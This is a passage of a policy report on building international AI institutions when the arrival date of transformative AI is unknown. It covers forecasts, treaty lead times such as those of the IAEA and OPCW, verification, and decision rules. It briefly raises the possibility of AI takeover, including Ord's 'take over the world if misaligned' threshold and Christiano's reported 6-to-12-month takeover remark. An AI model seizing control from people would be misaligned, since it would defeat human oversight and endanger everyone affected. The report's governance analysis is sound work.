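# Designing international AI institutions when the arrival date of transformative AI is unknown

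## What is uncertain about the arrival of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the policy research organisation RAND, traces roughly that definition to Holden Karnofsky, who gave it in 2016 while at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Forecasters have since tried to define it in measurable terms, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Informed people's estimates of its arrival range from next year to the next century, and some doubt that it will come at all.

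International institutions are one proposed way to manage transformative AI. The term covers treaties such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bind the states that join them; organisations with their own staff and budget, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency; standing forums like the G7, where governments meet without binding one another; and standards bodies, whose members write technical specifications for others to adopt. Most of these take years to build, so their designers have to guess what conditions the institutions will face. An inspectorate planned for 2040 does little good if the systems it should inspect appear in 2028, and an emergency pact drafted around today's companies and chips may fit the world of 2045 badly.

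An arrival date is the year in which AI crosses the threshold used in a given forecast. A timeline is a person's whole probability distribution over arrival dates, so "2035" is not a timeline, though people often use the word that way. Thresholds vary considerably between forecasts. Many forecasters prefer artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Unlike transformative AI, which is defined by its effects on the world, AGI is defined by what a system can do.

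### Capability, deployment and transformation

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that forecasters often treat as one. Capability arrives when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms have built that ability into widely used products or workflows. Transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale.

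Capability, deployment and transformation each have their own date because different things delay them. Computing power, data and research ideas limit capability. A company may delay deployment by keeping a capable system in-house for legal or strategic reasons. Transformation depends on firms reorganising their work and on physical infrastructure. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first factories adopted electricity. The delay may be shorter for AI, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months and a sufficiently capable system could help firms adopt it. Because capability can arrive years before transformation, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

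RAND's advice, written mainly for American officials, is to match each policy to the event that matters for it. This also applies to agreements between states. Governments that fear a system that can help design a pathogen need to act once the system exists, whether or not anyone can buy it, while governments that want to cushion unemployment can watch the labour market. An agreement about the pathogen risk is harder to design because the system is developed inside a private company in one country, where the other parties can't see it.

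### How far apart the forecasts are

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, collected many published forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) and added his own. The collection includes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project and is known for expecting AI early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more conservative forecasts, made in April and May by a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters" (people with strong records on ordinary forecasting questions). Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, showed the dates below in its list of AGI questions in July 2026.

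| Forecaster | Threshold | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI", by the site's own tests | August 2028 | |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system", by the site's own tests | October 2032 | |
| Ord | Able to take over the world if misaligned, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
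| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 | |
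| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 | |

The experts' median estimate of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's view, the chance of arrival is 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25), 40% by 2050, and 60% by 2065. Without assuming that agreement, the chance therefore reaches 50% somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

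Part of the spread comes from wording. The last two rows are 69 years apart but come from a single survey, although machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people would seem to leave little labour to automate. The figures that Sarma and colleagues relay also need some care, because language models did the primary drafting of their report under human direction. In one passage, they attribute to the 2023 survey a much looser threshold, carrying out most human professions as well as a typical person, which comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The table uses the stricter wording that Ord quotes.

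Forecasts also change, and lately they have moved towards earlier dates. In 2020, the Metaculus median for AGI was about 2070. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the group's dates had become slightly earlier again by August. Brendan Halstead's own probabilities were 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, both lower than their model gave him. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May, and 2028 or 2029 in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*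 (2026).

Forecasters most recently revised their timelines in November 2026, shortening them after a new report from the evaluation group METR, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research appears in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and he thinks some of his colleagues have overreacted.

Since the August update, Lifland and colleagues have forecast what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. This condition matters especially to institutional designers, because a treaty that restrained development would change the arrival date its drafters had used to plan it.

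### Why a single year misleads a planner

Nearly all of these distributions rise steeply to a peak and then have a long tail to the right. No single number describes such a shape well. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but Ord reads from it only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was four years away when Ord wrote, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. The most likely US presidential term for arrival is the next one, at 35%, so a planner who prepared only for that term would be wrong about two times in three. The distribution gives 28% to the current term, 13% to the term after next, and 24% to everything later.

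Forecasts are also hard to communicate. Ord thinks most listeners hear "four years" as "between three and five", and start to complain once the named year has passed. This has already been a problem for the scenario *AI 2027*, to which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Even Sarma and colleagues describe Kokotajlo as having moved from about 2027 to about 2030, which at least partly compares the most likely year of one distribution with the median of another. Ord worries that people who warn about AI will lose credibility if a famous date passes uneventfully. An institution would run the same risk if its founders had justified it to parliaments by citing a single year.

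Ord argues for a broad probability distribution over arrival dates, for two reasons. The first is that well-informed people from different fields, with different evidence, disagree. Someone who holds a narrow range assumes that their peers rarely judge the question better than they do, when by Ord's reckoning peers do so about half the time. The second reason is that individual experts are themselves unsure. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from individual experts' own uncertainty.

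One objection is that some peers are better placed to judge than others. People inside the leading companies see systems months before others do, and Mowshowitz complains that forecasters waited for METR's report before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. This is a fair reason to move some weight towards early dates, but a weaker reason to narrow the distribution, because the same companies gain from the belief that their technology is about to transform everything. Mowshowitz, who is at the early end of the debate, rejects both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans with no fallback if nothing decisive happens in 2027.

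A broad distribution also contains more information than saying the date is unknown. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years. He compares a minister who picks the most comfortable credible date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

### A measured trend that fixes no date

The best-known measurement of AI progress comes from METR. Its researchers collect tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each takes a skilled human. They then run AI agents on the same tasks to find each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months. "Time Horizon 1.1" (METR, January 2026) includes a table that puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though METR later cut the table's values for recent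 models by up to 20%. In April the AI Futures Project estimated a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

The arithmetic below extends the line toward transformative AI, starting from 16 hours in April 2026 and assuming steady doubling. The results are not METR's forecasts.

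| Horizon taken as the threshold | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (170 hours) | January 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | December 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | October 2028 | September 2029 | April 2032 |

The same measurement gives dates more than five years apart, depending on two assumptions that the data do not settle. Lifland and colleagues do not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They add that people disagree strongly about whether the horizon will keep doubling at a steady rate or double ever faster, and that this leads to vastly different predictions.

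For this reason they now rely instead on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simple version of their model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift today is *U*, the threshold is *U\** and the doubling time is *T*, the wait is *T* × log₂((*U\** − 1)/(*U* − 1)). Kokotajlo's median estimates are *U* = 2, *U\** = 20 and *T* = 5 months, which gives 21 months, or spring 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, closer to what surveys of Anthropic's staff imply, moves the date to November 2027. If present uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, the date moves to spring 2030.

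Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The agreement probably deserves less weight than he gives it, because he supplied the guesses for each method himself, and he and his co-authors concede that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed what they already thought.

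It is also uncertain whether test tasks resemble real work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks completed inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and he finds that the gap is widening. His evidence covers a few months and two companies, but it concerns actual work, which METR's suite only approximates. Lifland and colleagues use a different method and find a smaller shortfall, judging that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

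Expert judgement doesn't settle the arrival date either. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the longest 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or ten months at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months. Either the panel expected the trend to break or many of its members hadn't extrapolated it. Even if they were wrong about the horizon, we would still know only about capability on software tasks, and deployment and transformation have obstacles of their own.

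### Speed, severity and who leads

Even someone who knew the arrival date would lack much of what a designer needs.

One uncertainty is how fast capabilities will improve after AI reaches human level, a process called takeoff. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, calls the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes or days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined a slow takeoff economically, as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. People disagree about takeoff speed because they disagree about what will happen once AI does most AI research. Some expect a feedback loop that produces years of progress in months or weeks. Others expect AI to speed up research slightly at first and dramatically later, with visible effects at each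 step. A third group thinks hardware, data or missing theoretical insights will hold the process back for a decade or more.

The speed of takeoff and the date of arrival vary independently. Sarma and colleagues note that even *AI 2027*, with its very early arrival, may be consistent with a gradual takeoff. They also describe a combination that especially worries some researchers, in which capabilities advance quickly inside laboratories while the economy barely changes, leaving outsiders little to observe. An international body would then have much less warning than the arrival date alone suggests. Christiano set out the case for continuous and observable progress in 2018. Mowshowitz reports that in November 2026 Christiano said the world is on pace for very rapid progress very soon, with a takeover by AI possible within 6 to 12 months.

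How much AI will change the world is also uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to the level of electricity, 24% to the level of agriculture and 11% to the top level, which the scale illustrates with the rise of humans. The top two levels together get 35%, and the definition of transformative AI uses agriculture as one of its comparisons. Yet the panel's answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. Although the figures are not strictly comparable, because one set is averages and the other medians, they suggest that many experts think AI could change the world at least as much as agriculture did before it outperforms professionals in every desk job. An institution that waited for AGI as the panel defines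 it might therefore act too late.

It is also uncertain which companies and countries will lead, and therefore which countries a treaty could not do without. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects roughly the same companies and technologies as today, and the same American president. By 2035, a burst investment bubble might have eliminated the current leaders, American export controls might have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own, and China might have invaded Taiwan, on which Western countries depend for chips. Even the present lead is hard to measure. Lifland and colleagues cite an index that puts the best Chinese models about four months behind the American ones, but argue that the true gap is probably larger, because a four-month gap would imply a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, which doesn't seem to exist. Leadership may also depend on whether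 one is considering invention or adoption. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a technology through their economies over those that invented it.

### Why the disagreement should last

Sarma and colleagues expect experts to keep disagreeing until AGI arrives or demonstrably fails to. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions, so sharing more information won't be enough to resolve the disagreement.

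The arrival of AGI is hard to forecast partly because it would happen only once and hasn't happened yet, so no track record shows which forecasters to trust. Researchers who examined 95 past predictions about AI could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Skill at short-range forecasting may not transfer to this question. In one long tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated the risks of AI for months and still disagreed widely.

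The evidence that might change minds also tends to arrive late or stay private. To judge whether present methods are sufficient, RAND researchers would look at training runs costing $10 billion or more, and at whether the resulting models can solve problems unlike those they were trained on. AI companies hold the most informative records of how much AI is speeding up AI research. People who expect AI to spread quickly through the economy can dismiss today's modest productivity figures as irrelevant to far more capable systems, and no current data could refute them. Public tests become less informative as models approach full marks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data alone won't resolve the dispute.

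Forecasts can also affect when transformative AI arrives, by attracting investment or prompting regulation, and the people who make them know this. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to get governments to take the technology more seriously.

The disagreement has shifted toward earlier dates. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that a "short" timeline meant 10 to 20 years before ChatGPT, and that many people with "long" timelines now give those same figures. Sarma and colleagues also see the gap between optimistic and pessimistic estimates narrowing, though a panel that puts a quarter of its conditional probability after 2065 shows little sign of this.

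Members of the AI Futures Project share a model and talk constantly, yet one of its forecasters attributed his main difference with Kokotajlo over the automated coder to "vibes", meaning a feeling about where progress in coding agents is heading. When a reader asked whether another year of data would at least reduce the uncertainty, the group replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow, because the remaining probability would spread over more years if AI turned out to be further off than it had seemed.

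## How long international institutions take to build

An institution's lead time runs from the decision to create it until it can use the powers it needs. Both ends are hard to date. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy their stocks under inspection. *Chemical Weapons*, from the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), gives 12 years of negotiation before diplomats agreed on the text in September 1992. A participant in the talks, writing for Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 2022), puts the figure at about 20 years, starting from the signing of a treaty on biological weapons in 1972. Chemical weapons had already been on the agenda of the Geneva disarmament talks since August 1968, according to FAS's *CWC Timeline*. An estimate based on a past treaty's lead time can therefore be off by a decade, apart from any error in forecasting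 AI.

### The steps and their order

An institution with real powers usually goes through seven steps. Governments put a problem on the agenda, negotiate a text, sign it and ratify it, which often requires a vote in parliament. The new organisation then hires staff, works out technical methods such as sampling and measurement, and uses its powers for the first time.

Some of these steps must legally happen in order. States can't ratify a text they haven't finished, and inspectors can't enter a foreign factory until its government has accepted inspections. Hiring, training and technical work mostly need money and a building, so they can start while parliaments are still debating ratification.

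The founders of the OPCW, the organisation that implements the chemical weapons ban, used this freedom well. States created a Preparatory Commission on 13 January 1993, the day the convention opened for signature and more than four years before it entered into force. The OPCW Preparatory Commission's *Final Report* (1997) describes expert groups on inspection procedures, equipment and confidentiality, a laboratory that opened in September 1996, and 148 trainee inspectors who began their courses in January 1997. The convention entered into force that April, 180 days after the 65th ratification. The commission expanded from 123 authorised posts to 229 in those 180 days, and had filled 175 of them by 11 April.

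Preparation could not speed up ratification. The commission's planners had allowed for the 65th ratification, which started the final 180 days, to come as early as July 1994, but it came at the end of October 1996. The commission decided by consensus, and after four years it still had a list of unresolved questions, which it passed to the new organisation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed in law for years before it could inspect anything. President Eisenhower proposed it to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. According to the IAEA's chronology (2016), 81 nations approved its Statute on 23 October 1956, and the Statute entered into force on 29 July 1957, three years and eight months after the speech. A preparatory commission worked during ratification, but the IAEA describes its task as arranging the first general conference. In 1959 the agency's safeguards division,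 which was to check that countries did not divert nuclear material to weapons, had five professionals, two secretaries and no inspectors. Grumm, who later ran the agency's inspections, adds in *IAEA safeguards* that the division had no budget of its own and no facilities to inspect.

The agency's board approved the first inspection rules in January 1961. IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards* records that these rules covered only small reactors until the board extended them to large ones in 1964. The first inspection took place at a research reactor in Norway in 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech and about five years after the agency was legally established.

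The IAEA's powers grew slowly after that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from March 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. Officials then spent several years turning phrases such as "timely detection" into quantities an inspector could use. Grumm counts 40 inspectors in 1970 and 190 in 1986, though recruitment and training fell behind the number of new facilities for part of the 1970s. Inspections still concentrated on what governments declared. Iraq concealed a weapons programme despite a comprehensive inspection agreement, and the IAEA needed additional legal authority to look for undeclared work. Its board approved a model protocol for that purpose in May 1997. Counting from 1953, the agency took eight years to gain the power to check a declared reactor and more than forty to gain the power to search for a hidden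 one. An AI treaty's drafters would have to decide which of these powers inspectors need before they could estimate a lead time.

### Waiting for ratification

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, often described as the first binding international treaty on the subject, requires that AI be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United States and Britain were among the first to sign. It needs only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. Two years later only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article that draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. Signatories must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. But the conference of its parties,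 which would interpret the text and monitor how governments apply it, cannot start work until the treaty takes effect. Jimoh calls the treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but, for now, mostly a signal in practice.

A treaty that needs few ratifications can take longer to enter into force than one that needs many. The IAEA came into existence nine months after governments approved its Statute, with 26 ratifications by the count in World Nuclear News' *IAEA celebrates 60th anniversary* (2017). Britain and Germany, two close allies, took about 15 months to bring their Kensington Treaty on defence, AI and other matters into force, as Report's *Британия и ФРГ ратифицировали договор о сотрудничестве в обороне и ИИ* (2026) shows.

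| Agreement | Opened for signature | In force | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | October 1956 | July 1957 | 9 months |
| Vienna Convention (ozone layer) | March 1985 | September 1988 | 3 years 6 months |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 | Not by September 2026 | At least 2 years |
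| Kensington Treaty | July 2025 | October 2026 | 1 year 3 months |

Negotiators can overlap steps that look sequential, as they did with the two ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention, governments promised to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but accepted no limits on particular chemicals. They negotiated those limits while countries were still ratifying the convention, and signed the Montreal Protocol, which set them, a year before the convention took effect. The limits became binding less than four years after the convention was first signed, and the parties could later tighten them through a special adjustment procedure.

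The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) also split their Pandemic Agreement in two, but in a way that stops the overlap. They adopted the main text in May 2025 and postponed an annex on how countries share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and tests developed from them. Negotiators missed the WHO assembly's target of May 2026 for the annex, and after a ninth round of talks in November they were aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). No country can ratify any of the agreement until the annex is finished, as Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) explains. The link is probably deliberate, because a country that supplies pathogen samples would lose leverage over the annex if the main text were already in force.

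The open points in the annex are basic. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and what a country must do when it detects one. Some delegations told his organisation, the campaign group Third World Network, that they saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. They took this view even though a pandemic had recently killed millions of people, which is a reason to doubt that agreement on the seriousness of AI risk would by itself produce a quick text.

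Governments can bring an international institution into legal existence sooner by leaving difficult details out of the treaty, but the institution must then settle those details before it can do its work. The IAEA's founders left inspection rules to the agency. Its Statute entered into force quickly, but the agency then spent more than three years without inspection rules.

### Attempts that failed

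Most of these cases ended with an institution, so they are a biased sample. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) starts the agency's history before Eisenhower's speech, with a failed attempt at international control of nuclear energy from 1946 to 1948. Measured from the first negotiations in 1946, the first inspection took 16 years, during which the Soviet Union, Britain and France all tested nuclear weapons. Lists of treaties omit attempts that never recover from such a failure, and talks that are still going on have no final duration. An average over completed treaties therefore makes institution building look quicker and more reliable than it is.

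The record may overstate the delay, because the best-documented treaties tend to have many members and elaborate inspections. A few governments with a narrower aim might move faster. But rules that don't need treaty ratification can also take years. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reports that a voluntary standard on AI risk management from the international standards bodies took four to five years, which Chris Meserole, head of the industry group Frontier Model Forum, considered far too long.

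### The chance of being ready in time

If an institution takes time *L* to build and AI crosses the relevant threshold after time *A*, the chance that the institution is ready in time is P(*A* > *L*). Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI arrives during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029, and a 35% chance that it arrives during the next. On his timeline, an institution that can act by January 2029 has a 72% chance of being ready in time, and one that needs until January 2033 has a 37% chance.

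Writing for Forethought in March 2026, Ord estimated about a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within three years, 20% within five, and 50% by 2038.

| Body can act by | Chance of being ready, Kokotajlo | Chance of being ready, Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | 72% | About 90% |
| Early 2031 | | About 80% |
| Early 2033 | 37% | |
| Early 2037 | 24% | |
| 2038 | | About 50% |

The columns refer to different events. Kokotajlo's is AI that matches top human experts, which a company could build in secret, while Ord's is AI powerful enough to take over the world and speed up science. This difference may explain some of the gap between the columns. An institution meant to control a narrower danger, such as AI that helps people design pathogens, might have to be ready before either event. Kokotajlo's column may also be slightly too optimistic now, because his group has moved its forecasts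 earlier since Ord read the figures.

On Kokotajlo's view, a body that can already be set up fairly quickly gains the most from starting earlier. Moving its start from 2033 to 2029 adds 35 percentage points to the chance that it starts before transformative AI arrives, or almost nine points per year, while moving it from 2037 to 2033 adds only 13. Ord's distribution is flatter. Cutting the lead time from five years to three adds about 10 points and cutting it from twelve to five adds about 30, so each year saved adds between four and five points in both cases.

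If governments decided in January 2027 to create an AI agency and then moved at the IAEA's pace, the agency would legally exist by about September 2030. That is close to Kokotajlo's median arrival date, so on his forecast the agency would have roughly even odds of existing before transformative AI arrives. It would carry out its first inspection in 2035 or later, with at best a 24 to 37% chance of being in time on Kokotajlo's forecast and 50 to 80% on Ord's. The chemical weapons treaty took 17 years from the formation of a working group in March 1980 to its entry into force. At that pace, an AI treaty would take effect in 2044, with less than a 24% chance of being in time on Kokotajlo's forecast and less than 50% on Ord's.

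These figures assume that the institution will certainly be built. If negotiators succeed with probability *q*, the chance of readiness is *q* × P(*A* > *L*), so even odds of success reduce Ord's 80% to 40%. This affects the choice between a careful process and a hurried one. Suppose the careful process is certain to deliver a body by January 2033, while the hurried one has even odds of delivering it by January 2029 and otherwise fails permanently. The hurried process gives a 36% chance of readiness (0.5 × 72%) on Kokotajlo's figures, and the careful one gives 37%. On Ord's figures, the hurried process gives about 45% and the careful one roughly 70%, using a straight line between his figures for 2031 and 2038. People who expect AI early therefore have much more reason to accept a high risk of failure in return for speed than people with broader timelines do.

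The formula assumes that lead time and arrival date are independent, but they probably aren't. Alarming progress might frighten governments into negotiating faster, which would make the true chance of readiness higher than the table's estimate. It might equally convince them that they are close to winning a race and make them less willing to sign.

The formula also assigns no value to an institution that arrives late. Four countries already had nuclear weapons when the IAEA carried out its first inspection, yet Grumm credits international efforts, including the agency's, with helping to keep the number low afterwards. He was defending his own department, but an inspectorate can plausibly still help when each additional country adds to the danger. It would help much less if the first dangerous AI system could take over, a possibility Ord includes in his threshold.

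In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord does not think a long lead time is a reason to give up on a project. He estimates that the risk of being overtaken by AI could reduce the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even half. That loss is modest if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative, and he thinks international treaties are among the projects worth the wait.

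### Agreements concluded in months

Treaties can sometimes be agreed quickly. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty entered into force that October. It helped that the three governments had been discussing test bans since 1958 and knew one another's positions. Each could detect atmospheric tests with its own instruments. They left out underground tests, for which they had been unable to agree on inspections, and they had no organisation to staff.

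Other quick agreements involved the same sacrifice. The OPCW (2020) notes that states concluded the Biological Weapons Convention relatively quickly, but without any provision for verification. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to run a large secret biological weapons programme. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention on nuclear accidents, but they promised only to notify one another.

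The conference that approved the IAEA's Statute was quick, even though the agency was to have inspectors. Eighty-two states finished in little over a month, according to *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*. But twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had already prepared the draft.

Syria is the fastest case with inspectors on the ground. Its government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, and a month later the OPCW and the United Nations had a joint mission to eliminate its chemical weapons, with a target date of mid-2014 according to UNODA. The mission closed in September 2014, and the OPCW confirmed in January 2016 that all the weapons Syria had declared had been eliminated. The inspectors could start so soon because the OPCW had existed for 16 years, with trained staff and tested procedures, and because the Security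 Council had backed the plan with a resolution.

The OPCW moved slowly once the major powers disagreed. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW body to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, but in November 2017 it failed to agree on an extension. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the OPCW's own staff authority for this work in June 2018, and the new team published its first report in April 2020. Using an existing institution saves time on hiring and training, but it may still take years to give that institution a new power.

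Frontier AI has few of these advantages. Governments have no international AI inspectorate that they could redirect in a month. The Centre for Future Generations notes that satellites can find large data centres but can't show whether the computers inside are training a harmless language model or something with military uses. It regards the lack of robust verification as a fundamental barrier, and fears that meaningful cooperation may become possible only after serious incidents.

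Ord thinks people give up on verification too quickly, many of them after less than a day's thought. He points out that when the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their bomber fleets, they eventually hit on sawing aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the other side could see them from above. He suggests that the United States and China could destroy matching quantities of AI chips in a similar way. Chip reductions would be harder to verify, because bombers were easy to count, whereas nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have taken into China. Watching a rival destroy a thousand chips gives little information about how many it has left. Ord also mentions physical inspections, chips that report their location, and controls on the handful of companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Focusing on these companies would give AI negotiators an advantage that test-ban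 negotiators also had, a small number of parties whose cooperation matters most.

Developing and testing such methods can take as long as negotiating a treaty, but the work can begin before a treaty is ratified. The IAEA's staff started it only after the agency was founded, and they had no inspections to carry out before 1962. Governments that want to be able to act soon after signing an AI agreement could fund the equivalent research now, while they are still debating whether to have one.

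## Rules for choosing when the probabilities are disputed

An institution that won't be ready until January 2033 will probably be too late on Kokotajlo's timeline but in time on Ord's. Governments that can't agree on a timeline can either negotiate a compromise set of probabilities or choose a design by a rule that doesn't require probabilities. Decision theorists have several such rules, which often lead to different choices.

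A small example with invented numbers shows how they differ. Governments can choose between three designs. Under a strict regime, inspectors license and check large AI projects from the start. Under light rules with fast revision, companies only have to report what they are doing, but an international body can tighten the rules quickly. Under the third design, governments wait and create nothing until more is known. Each number in the table is a loss that combines harm from AI with the cost of the rules, so lower is better.

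| Design | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict regime now | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Light rules, fast revision | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| Wait | 90 | 60 | 5 |

The strict regime does best if AI arrives in 2028. It does worst if AI arrives in 2050, because companies would have spent two decades under rules they didn't yet need. Light rules do badly if AI arrives in 2028 because there is no time to tighten them.

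### Four rules

The expected loss of a design *d* is the sum of *p*(*f*) × *L*(*d*, *f*) over all futures *f*, where *p*(*f*) is the probability of a future and *L*(*d*, *f*) is the loss from the design in that future. The rule is to choose the design with the smallest expected loss. If the probabilities are 20% for 2028, 30% for 2035 and 50% for 2050, the strict regime has an expected loss of 35 (0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.5 × 40). Light rules have an expected loss of 23 and waiting has 38.5, so governments should choose light rules.

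Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs no probabilities. Governments using it find each design's largest loss in any future, max *L*(*d*, *f*), and choose the design for which this is smallest. (The name comes from the version with gains, where one maximises the minimum.) The largest losses here are 40 for the strict regime, 60 for light rules and 90 for waiting, so they should choose the strict regime under this rule.

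Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed minimax regret in the early 1950s. Regret is the difference between the loss from the chosen design and the loss from whichever design would have been best in the future that occurs: *R*(*d*, *f*) = *L*(*d*, *f*) − min *L*(*d′*, *f*), where *d′* runs over all the designs. For example, if AI arrives in 2050, waiting would have been best, with a loss of 5, so the strict regime's loss of 40 gives it a regret of 35. Minimax regret means choosing the design whose largest regret is smallest. The largest regrets are 35 for the strict regime, 30 for light rules and 60 for waiting, so light rules are again the choice.

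Robust satisficing looks for a design that does well enough in many futures, rather than the best design. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking for an option that meets a set benchmark. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND book by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, extends the idea to many futures. It calls a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of them under each of several value systems. In a simple version, governments set a tolerance *t* and choose the design for which *R*(*d*, *f*) ≤ *t* in the most futures. With a tolerance of 30, light rules pass in all three futures, the strict regime in two and waiting in one.

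| Design | Expected loss | Worst loss | Largest regret | Futures with regret of 30 or less |
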